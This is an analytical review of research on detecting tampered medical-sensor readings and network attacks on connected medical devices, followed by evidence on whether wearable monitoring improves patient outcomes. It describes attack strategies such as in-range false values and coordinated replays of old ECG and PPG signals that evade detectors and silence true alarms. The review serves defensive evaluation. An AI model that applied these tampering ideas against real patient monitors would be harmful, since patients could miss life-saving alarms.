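*DSTAN-Med* (Hasan, Islam and Hossain, 2026) reports that no public set of patient readings includes a real attack. Attacks on medical devices are crimes, and staging one on working hospital equipment could harm patients. Researchers therefore simulate attacks by altering genuine recordings. They know exactly which readings are false, but their results cover only the kinds of alteration they thought of.

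### A detector trained on altered readings

DSTAN-Med is a neural network that learns from windows of sensor readings labelled as altered or unaltered. It compares the sensors with each other and each moment in the window with the others. A false oxygen reading might not match the patient's breathing and heart rate, and it might also break the pattern of earlier readings. The full network had a sensitivity of 88.6%. This fell to 76.7% when Hasan and colleagues removed only the comparison over time, and to 79.4% when they removed only the comparison between sensors.

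The researchers tested four kinds of alteration: brief spikes, frozen values, gradual drifts and constant offsets. The table shows the results for the mildest alterations in three data sets. The last column gives the sensitivity of TranAD, the best of the four older detectors they tried.

| Data set | Source of the readings | Sensitivity | Precision | TranAD's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet 2012 | 3,643 intensive care records of vital signs | 73.3% | 87.6% | 65.6% |
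| MIMIC-III Waveform | 22,317 intensive care records of continuous signals | 72.5% | 86.8% | 64.2% |
| WESAD | 15 healthy volunteers with chest and wrist sensors | 68.2% | 84.4% | 60.8% |

The improvement over TranAD is similar in all three data sets, which is fairly good evidence that the design helps with these alterations. The evidence is weakest for wearables, because Hasan and colleagues kept 15% of the people in each data set for testing, which is only two or three of the 15 volunteers.

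Hasan and colleagues also tested DSTAN-Med on PhysioNet data with a mix of the four kinds of alteration. It had a sensitivity of 84.3% and a precision of 91.2%, so about nine in ten of its alarms were correct. They report a sensitivity of 88.6% for the full network in their comparison with partial networks, which also used mixed alterations in the PhysioNet data. They do not explain the difference.

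The detector's precision would be far lower in a hospital, because real alterations are rare. The researchers' rule for adding alterations implies that more than half of the windows contained one. If exactly half did, the mixed-test results would mean that the detector flagged about 8% of the unaltered windows. At that rate, if only one window in 1,000 were altered, about 1% of the detector's alarms would be correct.

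### The plausibility filter

DSTAN-Med's last step is a filter intended to remove false alarms. The filter cancels the network's alarm if every reading is within a medically possible range and no reading has changed implausibly fast.

This is hard to reconcile with the attacker Hasan and colleagues describe, who knows the possible ranges and keeps the false values inside them. Suppose a patient's oxygen saturation is 88% and someone slowly raises the reported value to 96%. Both values are possible, and so is a gradual change between them. If the patient's other readings are also plausible, the filter will cancel the alarm even when the network has correctly detected the alteration.

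Hasan and colleagues argue that an attacker could not easily deceive a clinician while respecting both the ranges and the limits on how fast readings can change, because the attacker would need live knowledge of the patient's condition. But many of their test alterations were small or gradual, so the filter should have cancelled some correct alarms. They report that the filter raised precision by 3.8 percentage points in the mixed test and that sensitivity rose by 0.2 points. The filter can only cancel alarms, so it cannot raise the network's sensitivity. Differences between training runs may explain the small rise, but they would not explain why the filter did not lower sensitivity.

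The speed limits may be part of the explanation. Hasan and colleagues set them for 25 readings a second, but the PhysioNet vital signs were recorded at irregular and much longer intervals. A patient's heart rate can easily change more between two of these readings than it could in a twenty-fifth of a second. The filter would then treat an ordinary change as implausible and keep the alarm. This could have preserved many correct alarms, but it would have preserved false ones too.

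The paper also describes the filter inconsistently. Its summary says the filter suppresses signatures that violate medical limits, while its formula suppresses alarms on readings within those limits. A hospital would need to know which version produced the results, and how many correct alarms the filter cancelled for each kind of alteration.

### Three kinds of alteration in intensive care recordings

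IoMT-SecAlarmBench, a test set that Ugwuabonyi and Perkins built, includes replays of genuine old waveforms, which Hasan and colleagues did not test. The test set uses 627 recordings from the 2015 PhysioNet challenge on false alarms, each with both an ECG and a PPG signal. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins altered 1,173 clean ten-second windows in dozens of ways and kept the originals, so they could check whether an alteration changed a monitor's decision. This is usually impossible after a real attack because nobody has the original signal.

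Six anomaly detectors were trained only on normal windows, then tested on 100 other recordings. Their AUPRC ranged from 0.82 to 0.90, compared with 0.54 for guessing. An isolation forest did better than the other five, which were all neural networks. It was also the only detector with features that directly compared the ECG with the PPG.

These overall scores hide large differences between kinds of alteration. For the table below, Ugwuabonyi and Perkins set each detector's threshold to flag 10% of normal windows in the validation data. They altered only the PPG signal.

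| Test windows | Share flagged, lowest to highest of the six detectors |
|---|---|
| Sustained false values outside the plausible range | 89% to 98% |
| Sustained false values inside the plausible range | 38% to 68% |
| Replay of a genuine older recording | 9.9% to 20.2% |
| Normal, unaltered | 5.0% to 10.6% |

The detector that caught 20.2% of the replays also flagged 10.6% of the normal windows. It was therefore only about twice as likely to raise an alarm during a replay as during normal monitoring, so an alarm was very weak evidence of an attack.

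A 10% false alarm rate is also far too high for a ward. A detector that classified a new ten-second window every ten seconds would raise about 860 false alarms per patient per day. With a stricter threshold, the detectors would catch even fewer alterations.

Replays are difficult to detect because the signal is real. An autoencoder, for example, can rebuild a genuine heartbeat from last week as accurately as one from today. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins also tried a detector designed for replays, which checked whether each heartbeat on the ECG was followed by a matching pulse in the PPG after a normal delay. It flagged 7.2% of replays and 5.6% of normal windows. The delay varies so much in intensive care patients that a short mismatch is hard to distinguish from normal variation.

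An attacker who alters both the ECG and the PPG may be easier or harder to detect, depending on whether the changes match. The six detectors were scored by AUROC on how well they distinguished each altered window from its own original. Scores were 0.72 to 0.83 when only the PPG was altered and 0.78 to 0.89 when both signals were altered independently. They fell to between 0.50 and 0.55, about the same as guessing, when both signals were replaced with old ECG and PPG data recorded at the same moment. Consistent changes to the apparent heart rate in both signals were just as hard to detect.

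Ugwuabonyi and Perkins see these failures as a limit of current general-purpose detectors, not as proof that replays can't be detected. They did not tune the detectors for this data, and ten seconds is a short time to detect that a recording is old. But they fixed all the alterations in advance, and a real attacker who could observe the detector's responses might do better.

A hospital would also need to know which signal to distrust. The researchers used separate isolation forests for the ECG and the PPG, and assumed that the more abnormal signal was the altered one. This method identified the altered signal 86% of the time overall but only 54% of the time for replays, where guessing would give 50%.

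Choosing a threshold can be hard even when a detector's AUPRC is stable. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins trained each detector five times from different random starting points. The AUPRC of one detector, USAD, barely changed between runs. But when they chose the threshold with the highest F1 score on the validation data, USAD flagged an average of 60% of normal windows, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Two hospitals could therefore train the same software on the same data and get very different numbers of false alarms.

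### Mistaking illness for an attack

Sensor faults also set off some of these detectors. With the threshold from the table, the isolation forest flagged 26% of windows with a fault or a false monitor alarm, compared with 5% of normal windows. A loose electrode disturbs the relationship between the ECG and the PPG much as tampering does. The five neural networks, however, tended to score windows with confirmed faults as more normal than genuinely normal windows, largely because a flat line is easy to reconstruct.

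Ugwuabonyi and Perkins then trained a random forest to sort abnormal windows into clinical events, faults and attacks, as staff must do when an alarm sounds. Unlike the six anomaly detectors, the random forest learned from labelled examples of attacks.

| True cause | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Attack | 0.97 |
| Sensor fault or false monitor alarm | 0.67 |
| Clinical event | 0.04 |

The classifier recognised only two of the 92 windows with a real, life-threatening heart rhythm. It labelled 71 of them as attacks on the data and 19 as faults. When the researchers repeated the run with the samples in a different order, it recognised none.

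The classifier scored 0.97 for attacks, but a program that labelled every window an attack would have scored about 0.94, because attacks made up about 90% of the windows in this test. The classifier also labelled 40% of the fault windows as attacks.

Part of the problem is the shortage of real events. The training data had about 530 windows with a clinical event and more than 33,000 with an attack. Giving extra weight to the rare examples did not solve this. Cutting the events into more windows that overlapped heavily raised the F1 score for events to between 0.22 and 0.27, which is still poor.

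The researchers also checked whether the classifier was relying on the position of the attacks, which they had placed before the monitor's alarm, whereas the real events came after it. When they put attacks after the alarm as well, its F1 score for attacks stayed at about 0.97. It still recognised almost no real events, and when the attacks altered only the PPG, it labelled 87 of the 92 real events as attacks.

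A hospital that relied on this classifier could seriously harm patients. If a patient's heart stopped and the classifier labeled the readings as altered, staff might lose time checking the equipment. Attacks on readings are also much rarer than cardiac emergencies in intensive care, although they were more common in the training data. Software that detects possible tampering should therefore add a warning and leave the clinical alarm on.

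### Alarms that need two sensors to agree

Sounding an alarm only when two sensors agree can reduce false alarms. If an electrode comes loose, the ECG may go flat as though the heart had stopped, but the PPG will still show a pulse. For three alarms based on heart rate, Ugwuabonyi and Perkins compared this rule with one that used the ECG alone. They applied both rules to windows of data that ended when the original bedside monitor raised its alarm.

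| Windows in which the rule raised an alarm | ECG alone | ECG and PPG must agree |
|---|---|---|
| True alarm, stopped heart | 88% | 65% |
| True alarm, extremely slow heartbeat | 85% | 56% |
| True alarm, extremely fast heartbeat | 82% | 20% |
| False alarm, stopped heart | 52% | 4.5% |
| False alarm, extremely slow heartbeat | 42% | 0% |
| False alarm, extremely fast heartbeat | 40% | 20% |
| Normal window before the alarm | 15% | 3.7% |

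Requiring agreement removed most of the false alarms, although the 20% for a fast heartbeat is only one case out of five. It also caused many more real emergencies to be missed, even without an attacker. Detection fell most for a fast heartbeat because the software was worst at finding individual pulses in the PPG at high heart rates.

The same rule allows either sensor to prevent an alarm. If the ECG shows that the heart has stopped but someone has replaced the PPG signal with an old, healthy one, the signals conflict and no alarm sounds. A monitor that uses only the ECG would still sound the alarm.

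To measure this effect, the researchers took 47 windows from recordings with a true alarm. The two-sensor rule had raised an alarm on the original signals in each window. Replaying old PPG data silenced 38% of these alarms. Replaying matching old data in both signals silenced 48%, and this was one of the alterations that the six detectors could hardly distinguish from the original signals.

These percentages are imprecise because they come from only 47 windows. If the windows were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the 38% would be roughly 25% to 53%. The true uncertainty is larger, because up to three windows came from the same recording. The researchers also wrote their own alarm rules and did not test a commercial monitor. The study is good evidence that corrupting one signal can silence a true alarm under this kind of rule, but weak evidence of how often this would happen on a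 ward.

When the alarm relied on the ECG alone, altering the ECG created a false alarm in 17% of windows if the false values were inside the plausible range and in 41% if they were outside it. With the two-sensor rule, the rate never exceeded 2.2%. A hospital therefore has to weigh extra false alarms against the chance that a fault or an attack will suppress a real one.

A monitor could instead alert staff to check the patient when the sensors disagree. In the normal windows, the ECG alone would have raised an alarm 15% of the time and both sensors together 3.7% of the time, so about 11% of windows would have prompted a check. This is too many for a ward unless the software first waits to see whether the disagreement lasts. Waiting is dangerous if the heart has stopped, so it may be safer to accept more false alarms for that condition.

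Some alterations are hard to detect but have little effect on alarms. The six detectors missed most very brief spikes, but the spikes caused a false alarm in at most 2.1% of windows, because a single false beat rarely changes a decision that depends on several beats. Security tests should therefore measure how often an alteration changes an alarm as well as how often a detector finds it.

### Looking for attacks in network traffic

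A detector can check network traffic for a sudden increase in messages, a device contacting an unfamiliar address, or a change in the delay between messages, all without interpreting the patient's readings. Researchers often test such detectors on two public data sets, CICIoMT2024 and WUSTL-EHMS-2020.

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CIC IoMT dataset 2024* contains traffic from 40 devices, 25 real and 15 simulated. *A Tsetlin Machine-driven Intrusion Detection System for Next-Generation IoMT Security* (Jaiswal, Andersen and colleagues, 2026) lists a baby monitor, a sleep ring and a heart rate armband among the real ones. The institute ran 18 attacks in a laboratory. Many flooded a device with messages, while others scanned the network for weaknesses or imitated another device.

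The data set describes only the traffic, such as message sizes and rates, and has no patient readings. It can therefore be used to test whether a system detects a flood that stops an oximeter's readings from arriving, but not whether it detects that someone has changed an oxygen saturation from 88% to 96%.

Scores on CICIoMT2024 are often nearly perfect. *Deep Learning for Cyber Threat Detection and Mitigation in Healthcare-IoT* (2026) reports 99.90% accuracy in separating attacks from normal traffic. *Enhanced Anomaly Detection in IoMT Networks using Ensemble AI Models* (Chandekar, Mehta and Chandan, 2025) reports 100% on test data for flooding attacks.

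High accuracy is easy to reach on this data because less than 3% of the traffic is normal, so a program that labeled every record an attack would be about 97% accurate. *Securing Healthcare with Deep Learning* (2024) reports 230,339 normal records, and *CICIoMT2024 Cleaned Dataset and EDA Outputs* (2026) reports a total of about 8.8 million. On a hospital network, most traffic is normal. If a detector wrongly flagged even 0.1% of a million normal records a day, staff would have 1,000 false alarms to investigate.

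Floods are also easy to recognise. Jaiswal and colleagues compared nine classifiers on the Bluetooth part of the data, where flooding is the only attack, and all of them were at least 99.4% accurate. Their own classifier, which learns readable if-then rules, scored 99.5%. Accuracy ranged from 44.7% to 90.7% when the classifiers had to sort traffic from Wi-Fi and MQTT, a messaging system that many small devices use, into normal traffic and five kinds of attack. The rule-based classifier did best, but the comparison is not quite equal because they had balanced its training data with artificial examples and used a different method for several of the others.

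A flood can also cause data leakage, because its huge numbers of nearly identical messages can end up in both the training and test data. As a precaution, *MSCA-Net* removed near-duplicate records before training. It also removed network addresses, since an address could directly identify the attacker's computer.

### The address that gave away the answer

WUSTL-EHMS-2020 is more relevant to altered readings, because it combines network traffic with measurements from a patient. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *WUSTL EHMS 2020 Dataset for Internet of Medical Things (IoMT) Cybersecurity Research*, sensors on a patient's body sent readings through a gateway to a server, and a laptop between the gateway and the server carried out the attacks. Each sample has 35 measures of the traffic and eight of the patient. Of the 16,318 samples, 2,046 (12.5%) are attacks.

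The researchers labelled a sample as an attack if it came from the attacker's laptop, which they identified by its MAC address, a hardware identifier carried in network messages. That address is also one of the features in the data set, so a classifier that receives all the features can reach a perfect score by learning the address alone. In a real hospital, nobody would know the attacker's address beforehand.

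Ugwuabonyi and Perkins measured how much this matters by training a random forest on different sets of features.

| Features available to the classifier | Share of attacks detected (recall) | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Device identifiers removed | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Identifiers and traffic flags removed | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Identifiers, flags and packet counter removed | 0.47 | 0.73 |
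| Patient measurements only | 0.65 | 0.66 |

Most of the drop came from removing the identifiers, such as MAC addresses and port numbers. Traffic flags, which help manage a connection, can contain legitimate evidence of an attack, so removing them may be too strict. The packet counter is another shortcut because it rises throughout the recording and can reveal when the attacks took place.

Guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.125, so the classifier was still useful without the identifiers. Even these lower scores may be too high, because all the data came from a single session and Ugwuabonyi and Perkins split it at random, which leaves very similar samples in both the training and test sets.

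Many published accuracies on this data set are close to the perfect score in the first row. Alnasrallah, Siraj and Alrikabi (2025) report 99.93% in *Enhancing IDS for the IoMT based on advanced features selection*. Tarish, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-free evaluation of task-aware Nyström sampling for IoMT intrusion detection*, list earlier results from about 93% to 99.85%. They found no study that documented setting the test data aside before choosing features and scaling the measurements. When they did this, their accuracy was 92.89%.

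This does not prove that leakage inflated any particular result. Tarish and colleagues point out that a study may have separated its data properly without describing how, and Ugwuabonyi and Perkins did not rerun the earlier studies. But a near-perfect score on this data set is weak evidence of a good detector unless the researchers removed the identifiers.

Accuracy also makes the remaining differences look small. On WUSTL-EHMS-2020, a program that never raised an alarm would be 87.5% accurate, and one that missed half of the attacks but raised no false alarms would be about 94% accurate. The difference between programs with 93% and 99.9% accuracy is much clearer in their recall.

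### What the missed attacks were

In WUSTL-EHMS-2020, the laptop changed the messages in some attacks and only read them in others, which are labeled spoofing. The recall of 0.49 covers both kinds, so the share of altered readings that went unnoticed may not be half.

*On the Performance of Cyber-Biomedical Features for Intrusion Detection in Healthcare 5.0* (Lui, Siqueira and colleagues, 2025) reports results for each kind of attack with the source MAC address removed. All four classifiers found at least 99% of the altered messages. The best classifier on spoofing found 72% of the spoofing samples, while the random forest found only 7%.

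They counted about 58% of the attacks as spoofing. A random forest that found 99% of the altered messages and 7% of the others would detect about 45% of all attacks, close to the 49% in the audit. Most of the missed attacks were therefore probably eavesdropping, which violates the patient's privacy but does not falsify the readings on the screen.

This makes the classifiers look much better at detecting altered messages, but they may have learned to recognise one laptop. Lui and colleagues examined which features influenced their best classifier. To detect altered messages, it relied mainly on the amount of traffic and the delays between messages, and the patient's measurements had little effect. The researchers had also left in the source port, another identifier. A different computer might forward messages with different delays, and an attacker who had taken over the sensor itself might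 add no delay at all.

Testing on a second network would show whether a detector had learned something more general. *Explainable AI-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT Environments*, a review of detectors for all kinds of connected devices, includes one such test. A detector trained on one data set had an F1 score of 39% on another. When trained on the second instead, it scored 99% on the first. The heartbeat classifiers showed a similar asymmetry.

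Larger data sets will not help if they are unrealistic. Goumidi and Pierre (2025), in *Real-time anomaly detection in IoMT networks using stacking model*, criticise WUSTL-EHMS-2020 for its small size and few types of attack, and offer a replacement with 253,680 records. They built it from a health survey, so it contains no sensor streams, and 60% of its records are anomalous.

### Combining the evidence

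Ugwuabonyi and Perkins expect that detecting a well-coordinated attack will require evidence from outside the waveform, such as longer stretches of data, network traffic and authentication. All six of their detectors did badly on replays, but numbered messages with authentication tags are enough to detect these if the attacker does not have the key.

Machine learning is more useful when the key no longer protects the readings, such as when an attacker has taken over the device. The traffic may then look normal, so evidence of tampering has to come from the patient's other sensors. A sensor with its own key and route to the hospital is especially useful, because an attacker who controls one device cannot easily keep both sets of readings consistent.

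Researchers cannot yet test such a combination properly on these data sets. CICIoMT2024 has network traffic but no patient readings, IoMT-SecAlarmBench has waveforms but no traffic, and WUSTL-EHMS-2020 has traffic with only summary measurements of the patient. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins plan to add matching network traffic to a future version of IoMT-SecAlarmBench.

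## Whether detection helps patients

A correct alert helps a patient only if someone sees it, confirms the illness and acts in time, and the treatment works. Patients can be lost at each step, and the losses compound. Suppose 100 people with atrial fibrillation (AF) wear a detector that flags 80 of them. If half of those 80 see a doctor, an ECG confirms AF in 90% of those who do, and 80% of those diagnosed start treatment, only 29 of the original 100 receive it. Raising the detector's sensitivity from 80% to 90% would increase this to 32, while raising the share who see a doctor from 50% to 80% would increase it to 46.

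### From an alert to a diagnosis

Many people do not seek care after an alert. In the Japanese study of home ECGs, the "possible AF" message advised people to consult a physician. *Rates and predictors* found that only 399 of the 1,700 people who received one (23.5%) went to a clinic or hospital because of it within three months, and 289 had further tests. The median delay was 28 days among those who gave a usable date. People who felt no palpitations on the day of the alert had about half the odds of going, although screening is meant to find AF that causes no symptoms.

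Cardiologists confirmed AF in only 220 of the 1,700, so ignoring the message was often harmless. But *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after “Possible AF” alerts* estimates that 105 of those 220 still had no diagnosis from their own doctor after a year. It gets this figure by subtracting 115 new diagnoses from 220. The estimate is rough because the 115 come from questionnaires sent to everyone who had an alert, so they may include people outside the 220, and 44 of the 220 did not answer the 12-month questionnaire. Cardiologists read the ECGs only after the recording period and did not tell participants the results, so any benefit from the alert depended on how people responded to an automatic message.

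The EQUAL trial in the Netherlands, reported in *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (Van Steijn, Blommestijn and colleagues, 2026), randomised 437 people aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke to six months with an Apple Watch or to usual care. Participants in the watch group recorded a 30-second ECG when they had symptoms or the watch reported an irregular pulse. According to TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients*, two cardiac nurses reviewed the recordings within 24 hours and discussed suspicious ones with a cardiologist. If the cardiologist confirmed atrial fibrillation, the clinical team phoned the patient.

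The trial found new AF in 21 of 219 people with a watch (9.6%) and five of 218 with usual care (2.3%). The difference of 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 11.7) means one additional diagnosis for every 14 people given a watch. Everyone diagnosed started anticoagulants, drugs that make blood less likely to clot. The review step also prevented unnecessary treatment. Software had labelled at least one ECG as AF in 37 people, and 17 of them did not have it.

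This is good evidence that a watch combined with prompt review finds more AF. Randomisation should have made AF about equally common in both groups, but people in usual care had no watch to detect silent episodes. The researchers asked them to report any new diagnoses, according to NEJM Clinician. All five cases in the usual-care group had caused symptoms, compared with nine of the 21 in the watch group.

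### Why more diagnoses may not mean fewer strokes

EQUAL was far too small to measure an effect on strokes. The only major cardiovascular events were a stroke and a cardiovascular death in the watch group and two heart attacks in the usual-care group. Emergency department visits were less common in the watch group (5.9% versus 8.3%), but a difference this size could easily be due to chance.

The expected benefit is also small in a group of this size. The ARTESiA trial, published in 2023, gives a rough estimate. It compared the anticoagulant apixaban with aspirin in 4,012 people whose pacemakers or other implants had recorded short episodes of AF without symptoms. Strokes and clots elsewhere in the body occurred at a rate of 0.78% a year with apixaban and 1.24% with aspirin, a difference of 0.46 percentage points. If treatment lowered the rate by the same amount in the 16 additional patients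 in EQUAL's watch group, it would prevent one such event about every 14 years. Even if their risk were five times as high, it would prevent one about every three years.

Anticoagulants also cause bleeding. In ARTESiA, the rate of major bleeding while people were taking their assigned drug was 1.71% a year with apixaban and 0.94% with aspirin. A stroke often does more lasting damage than a bleed, so the number of bleeds caused can't simply be subtracted from the number of strokes prevented. But treating very brief AF found by a detector in people at low risk of stroke could expose them to bleeding for little benefit. This is one reason why, as Stump and colleagues note, a watch's optical alert alone should not lead to anticoagulation.

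Several larger trials have measured strokes directly. The three in the table tested whether looking for silent AF helps older people, though none used a watch.

| Trial | People | Monitoring | AF diagnosed, screened against usual care | Strokes, screened against usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOOP | 6,004 | A recorder under the skin, for about three years | 31.8% against 12.2% | 4.5% against 5.6%, including clots elsewhere |
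| GUARD-AF | 11,905 | An ECG patch for 14 days | 5.0% against 3.3% | 0.7% against 0.6%, hospital admissions only |
| AMALFI | 5,040 | An ECG patch sent by post, for 14 days | 6.8% against 5.4% | 2.7% against 2.5% |

LOOP found the most additional AF, with nearly three times as many diagnoses in the screened group as in the control group. The stroke rate was 20% lower in the screened group, but the confidence interval ran from a 39% reduction to a 5% increase. Even a 39% reduction would be a much smaller change than the increase in diagnoses. Continuous recording also finds short, infrequent episodes, which probably carry less risk than the AF doctors find in ordinary care.

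GUARD-AF, reported in *Effect of Screening for Undiagnosed Atrial Fibrillation on Stroke Prevention* (2024), provides little evidence for or against screening because it stopped early, with less than a quarter of the planned 52,000 people enrolled. In AMALFI, which Wijesurendra, Pessoa-Amorim and colleagues describe in *Remote Screening for Asymptomatic Atrial Fibrillation*, doctors found much of the AF in the usual-care group without screening over two and a half years. Screening increased the average time on anticoagulants by only about two weeks per person, which is too little to have much effect on strokes.

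The most favourable result comes from STROKESTOP, a Swedish trial that invited people aged 75 or 76 to record ECGs at home with a handheld device. NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Clinical outcomes in systematic screening for atrial fibrillation (STROKESTOP)* reports results for 28,768 people. The main outcome combined strokes, clots elsewhere, bleeding that led to hospital admission, and death from any cause. It occurred in 31.9% of those invited and 33.0% of those not invited, or one fewer for every 91 invitations. The hazard ratio was 0.96, with a confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.00, so the benefit was only just statistically significant. Because the outcome includes deaths from any cause, this result alone doesn't show that screening prevented strokes.

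Only about half of those invited to STROKESTOP took part, which diluted any benefit. Comparing only the participants with the control group gives a larger effect, but people who accept an invitation tend to be healthier than those who don't. SAFER, a British trial, should avoid this dilution, according to an editorial quoted by Physician's Weekly. NIHR Cambridge BRC's *Cambridge-led study becomes largest randomised atrial fibrillation screening trial ever undertaken* (2025) gives 2028 as the expected date for SAFER's results. Other new trials still aim only at diagnosis. UCSF's *Can AI Boost A-Fib Detection and Diagnose Over Standard Monitoring?* (2026) announces a randomised trial of a blood pressure monitor that also screens for atrial fibrillation, with the goal of shortening the time to diagnosis.

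### Monitoring on hospital wards

On hospital wards, earlier detection has not consistently improved outcomes, even though treatment is readily available. Shaw and colleagues reviewed 67 studies and found that wearable monitors consistently led to earlier recognition of deterioration but had mixed effects on intensive care transfers and length of stay. Dong and Yang reached a similar conclusion. Studies that compared a ward before and after it introduced monitoring often reported fewer complications or shorter stays, while randomised trials found more limited effects.

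Before-and-after comparisons can easily be misleading, because a hospital that buys monitors may also train its nurses, change its rules for calling a doctor and add staff, and any of these could help patients. A randomised trial controls for changes that affect both groups, but not for training or attention that only the monitored group receives.

*Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* (Sossong, Kalaydjian and colleagues, 2026) collects pooled results from meta-analyses that compared continuous wearable monitoring with traditional monitoring. A ratio below 1 favours the wearable monitors.

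| Outcome | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Major events or complications | Odds ratio 0.71 | 0.38 to 1.31 |
| Admission to intensive care | Odds ratio 0.82 | 0.25 to 2.67 |
| Calls to a rapid response team | Risk ratio 0.61 | 0.26 to 1.43 |
| Length of stay | 0.09 days shorter | 0.46 days shorter to 0.28 days longer |
| Death, in one meta-analysis | Risk ratio 0.61 | 0.39 to 0.95 |

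The results for intensive care are almost uninformative, since the odds of admission could be a quarter as high with monitoring or more than twice as high. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because a good detector could increase admissions by prompting early transfers that may save lives. The result for length of stay is much more precise and makes an average reduction of more than about half a day unlikely.

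The lower death rate is the most important finding in the table but one of the least certain, because other meta-analyses did not find it. Deaths on ordinary wards are rare, so a trial must be very large to reliably detect a reduction. If 2% of patients died with traditional monitoring, a trial would need about 8,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of the size in the table, and many ward trials have had only a few hundred.

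A pilot trial of 226 patients in Leeds shows how uncertain the results of a trial that size can be. Downey and colleagues published it in 2018 as *Continuous Versus Intermittent Vital Signs Monitoring Using a Wearable, Wireless Patch in Patients Admitted to Surgical Wards*. All the patients had the usual nurse observations, and 140 also wore a patch that measured heart rate, breathing rate and temperature and alerted nurses to abnormal values. The trial randomised clusters of patients, not individuals.

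Patients with signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, received antibiotics after an average of 626 minutes with the patch and 1,013 minutes without it. A reduction this large could save lives, but one group had only 22 patients and the other 12, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely. The average stay was 13.3 days with the patch and 14.6 without, again with overlapping intervals.

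Readmission within 30 days looked better still, at 11.4% (16 of 140 patients) with the patch against 20.9% (18 of 86) without it. Treating the patients as independent gives a difference of 9.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 20 points in favour of the patch to one point against it. The true uncertainty is larger because the patients were clustered. The nurses also knew who was wearing a patch and may have watched those patients more closely. The trial was a reasonable basis for a larger one, but it could not establish that the patch helped.

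Many of the studies Dong and Yang reviewed did not fully report how staff set the alarms or when they called for help. If a trial omits these details and finds no benefit, readers cannot tell whether the detector failed, the nurses were too busy, or alarm fatigue had made them slow to respond.

### Heart failure at home

Two large trials, the German TIM-HF2 (published in 2018) and the American Tele-HF (2010), compared home monitoring with usual care in heart failure. They reached opposite results.

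| | TIM-HF2 | Tele-HF |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,571, with a hospital admission for heart failure in the past year | 1,653, recently in hospital for heart failure |
| Data sent each day | Weight, blood pressure, ECG, oxygen saturation and a rating of their own health | Weight and answers about symptoms, through an automated phone line |
| Who responded | Doctors and nurses at a monitoring centre, day and night | Staff at the patient's clinic, who checked the answers on weekdays |
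| Deaths, monitored against usual care | 7.9 against 11.3 per 100 patients a year | 11.1% against 11.4% over six months |
| Hospital outcome, monitored against usual care | 17.8 against 24.2 days a year lost to unplanned cardiovascular admissions or death | 49.3% against 47.4% readmitted for any reason within six months |

TIM-HF2 is good evidence that a home monitoring service can help some patients, although its result for days lost was only just statistically significant. Tele-HF was a large trial, and its results make a major benefit from the system it tested unlikely. About one in seven patients assigned to that system never used it, and by the last week only 55% were calling at least three times a week.

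The choice of measurements may explain part of the difference. Herkert and colleagues report that, as heart failure worsens, pressure in the heart starts to rise three to four weeks before a hospital admission, and variation in the time between beats falls at least two weeks before. Weight and symptoms change only a few days to a week before. A clinic that relies on weight and symptoms and doesn't check them over the weekend may have little time to adjust a patient's medicines.

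The trials also differed in their patients, countries and usual care, so comparing them can't show which part of TIM-HF2 led to its better results. It might have been the ECG and oxygen readings, the software that ranked patients by risk, or being able to reach a doctor at night.

For chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease with repeated flare-ups, researchers have evidence for separate steps between detection and patient benefit. Boyce and Prybutok (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Early Detection and Prediction of Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease Exacerbations*, report that measurable changes may begin 7 to 14 days before patients notice a flare-up, and that treatment within 48 hours of the first symptoms can reduce the risk of hospital admission by up to 40%.

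Treatment a week before symptoms is a different intervention from treatment two days after they start, so these findings cannot simply be combined. The flare-up might not respond to the same medicines that early, or might never develop even without treatment. Patients with false alerts would also take steroids or antibiotics unnecessarily. Boyce and Prybutok conclude that the prediction models still need testing on new patients in real time.

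### Separating the detector from the extra care

Besides the sensors, a monitoring programme usually includes a nurse who calls patients, explains their medicines, and notices when they sound breathless. That contact can help even if the sensor readings are useless. Sossong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which better communication with patients at discharge, which needs no sensor, lowered 30-day readmissions by 31% (risk ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.84).

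Extra contact doesn't always help, however. In BEAT-HF, an American trial published in 2016, heart failure patients received regular coaching calls from nurses and daily home monitoring. Within six months, 50.8% of them were readmitted to hospital, compared with 49.2% of patients receiving usual care. Without further evidence, we therefore can't attribute a benefit in TIM-HF2 to phone calls alone.

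A trial can isolate the value of the readings by giving every patient the same sensor but showing doctors the data from only a randomly chosen half. The CHAMPION trial, published in 2011, did this with 550 heart failure patients who had a pressure sensor implanted in an artery of the lung. Over six months, admissions for heart failure were about 30% lower among patients whose doctors could see the readings. But nurses employed by the manufacturer had also advised doctors on how to treat some of the patients in this group, but not in the other, and advisers to the FDA questioned how much of the benefit came from the sensor.

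A trial with three groups would show more clearly how much the detector itself helps. Suppose that 30% of patients return to hospital within six months with usual care, 24% with scheduled nurse calls, and 22% with the same number of calls timed by a detector. The whole programme lowers readmissions by eight percentage points, but six of these come from the calls and only two from the detector's timing. If the trial compared only the first and last groups, all eight points would appear to come from the monitoring programme, and a hospital might buy the sensors when hiring a nurse would have achieved most of the benefit.

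### The evidence for cleared devices

Few medical AI products have public evidence that they improve patients' health. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial, and their table classes four of those trials as retrospective. Twelve devices had results in the trial registry. Only three had a trial whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure.

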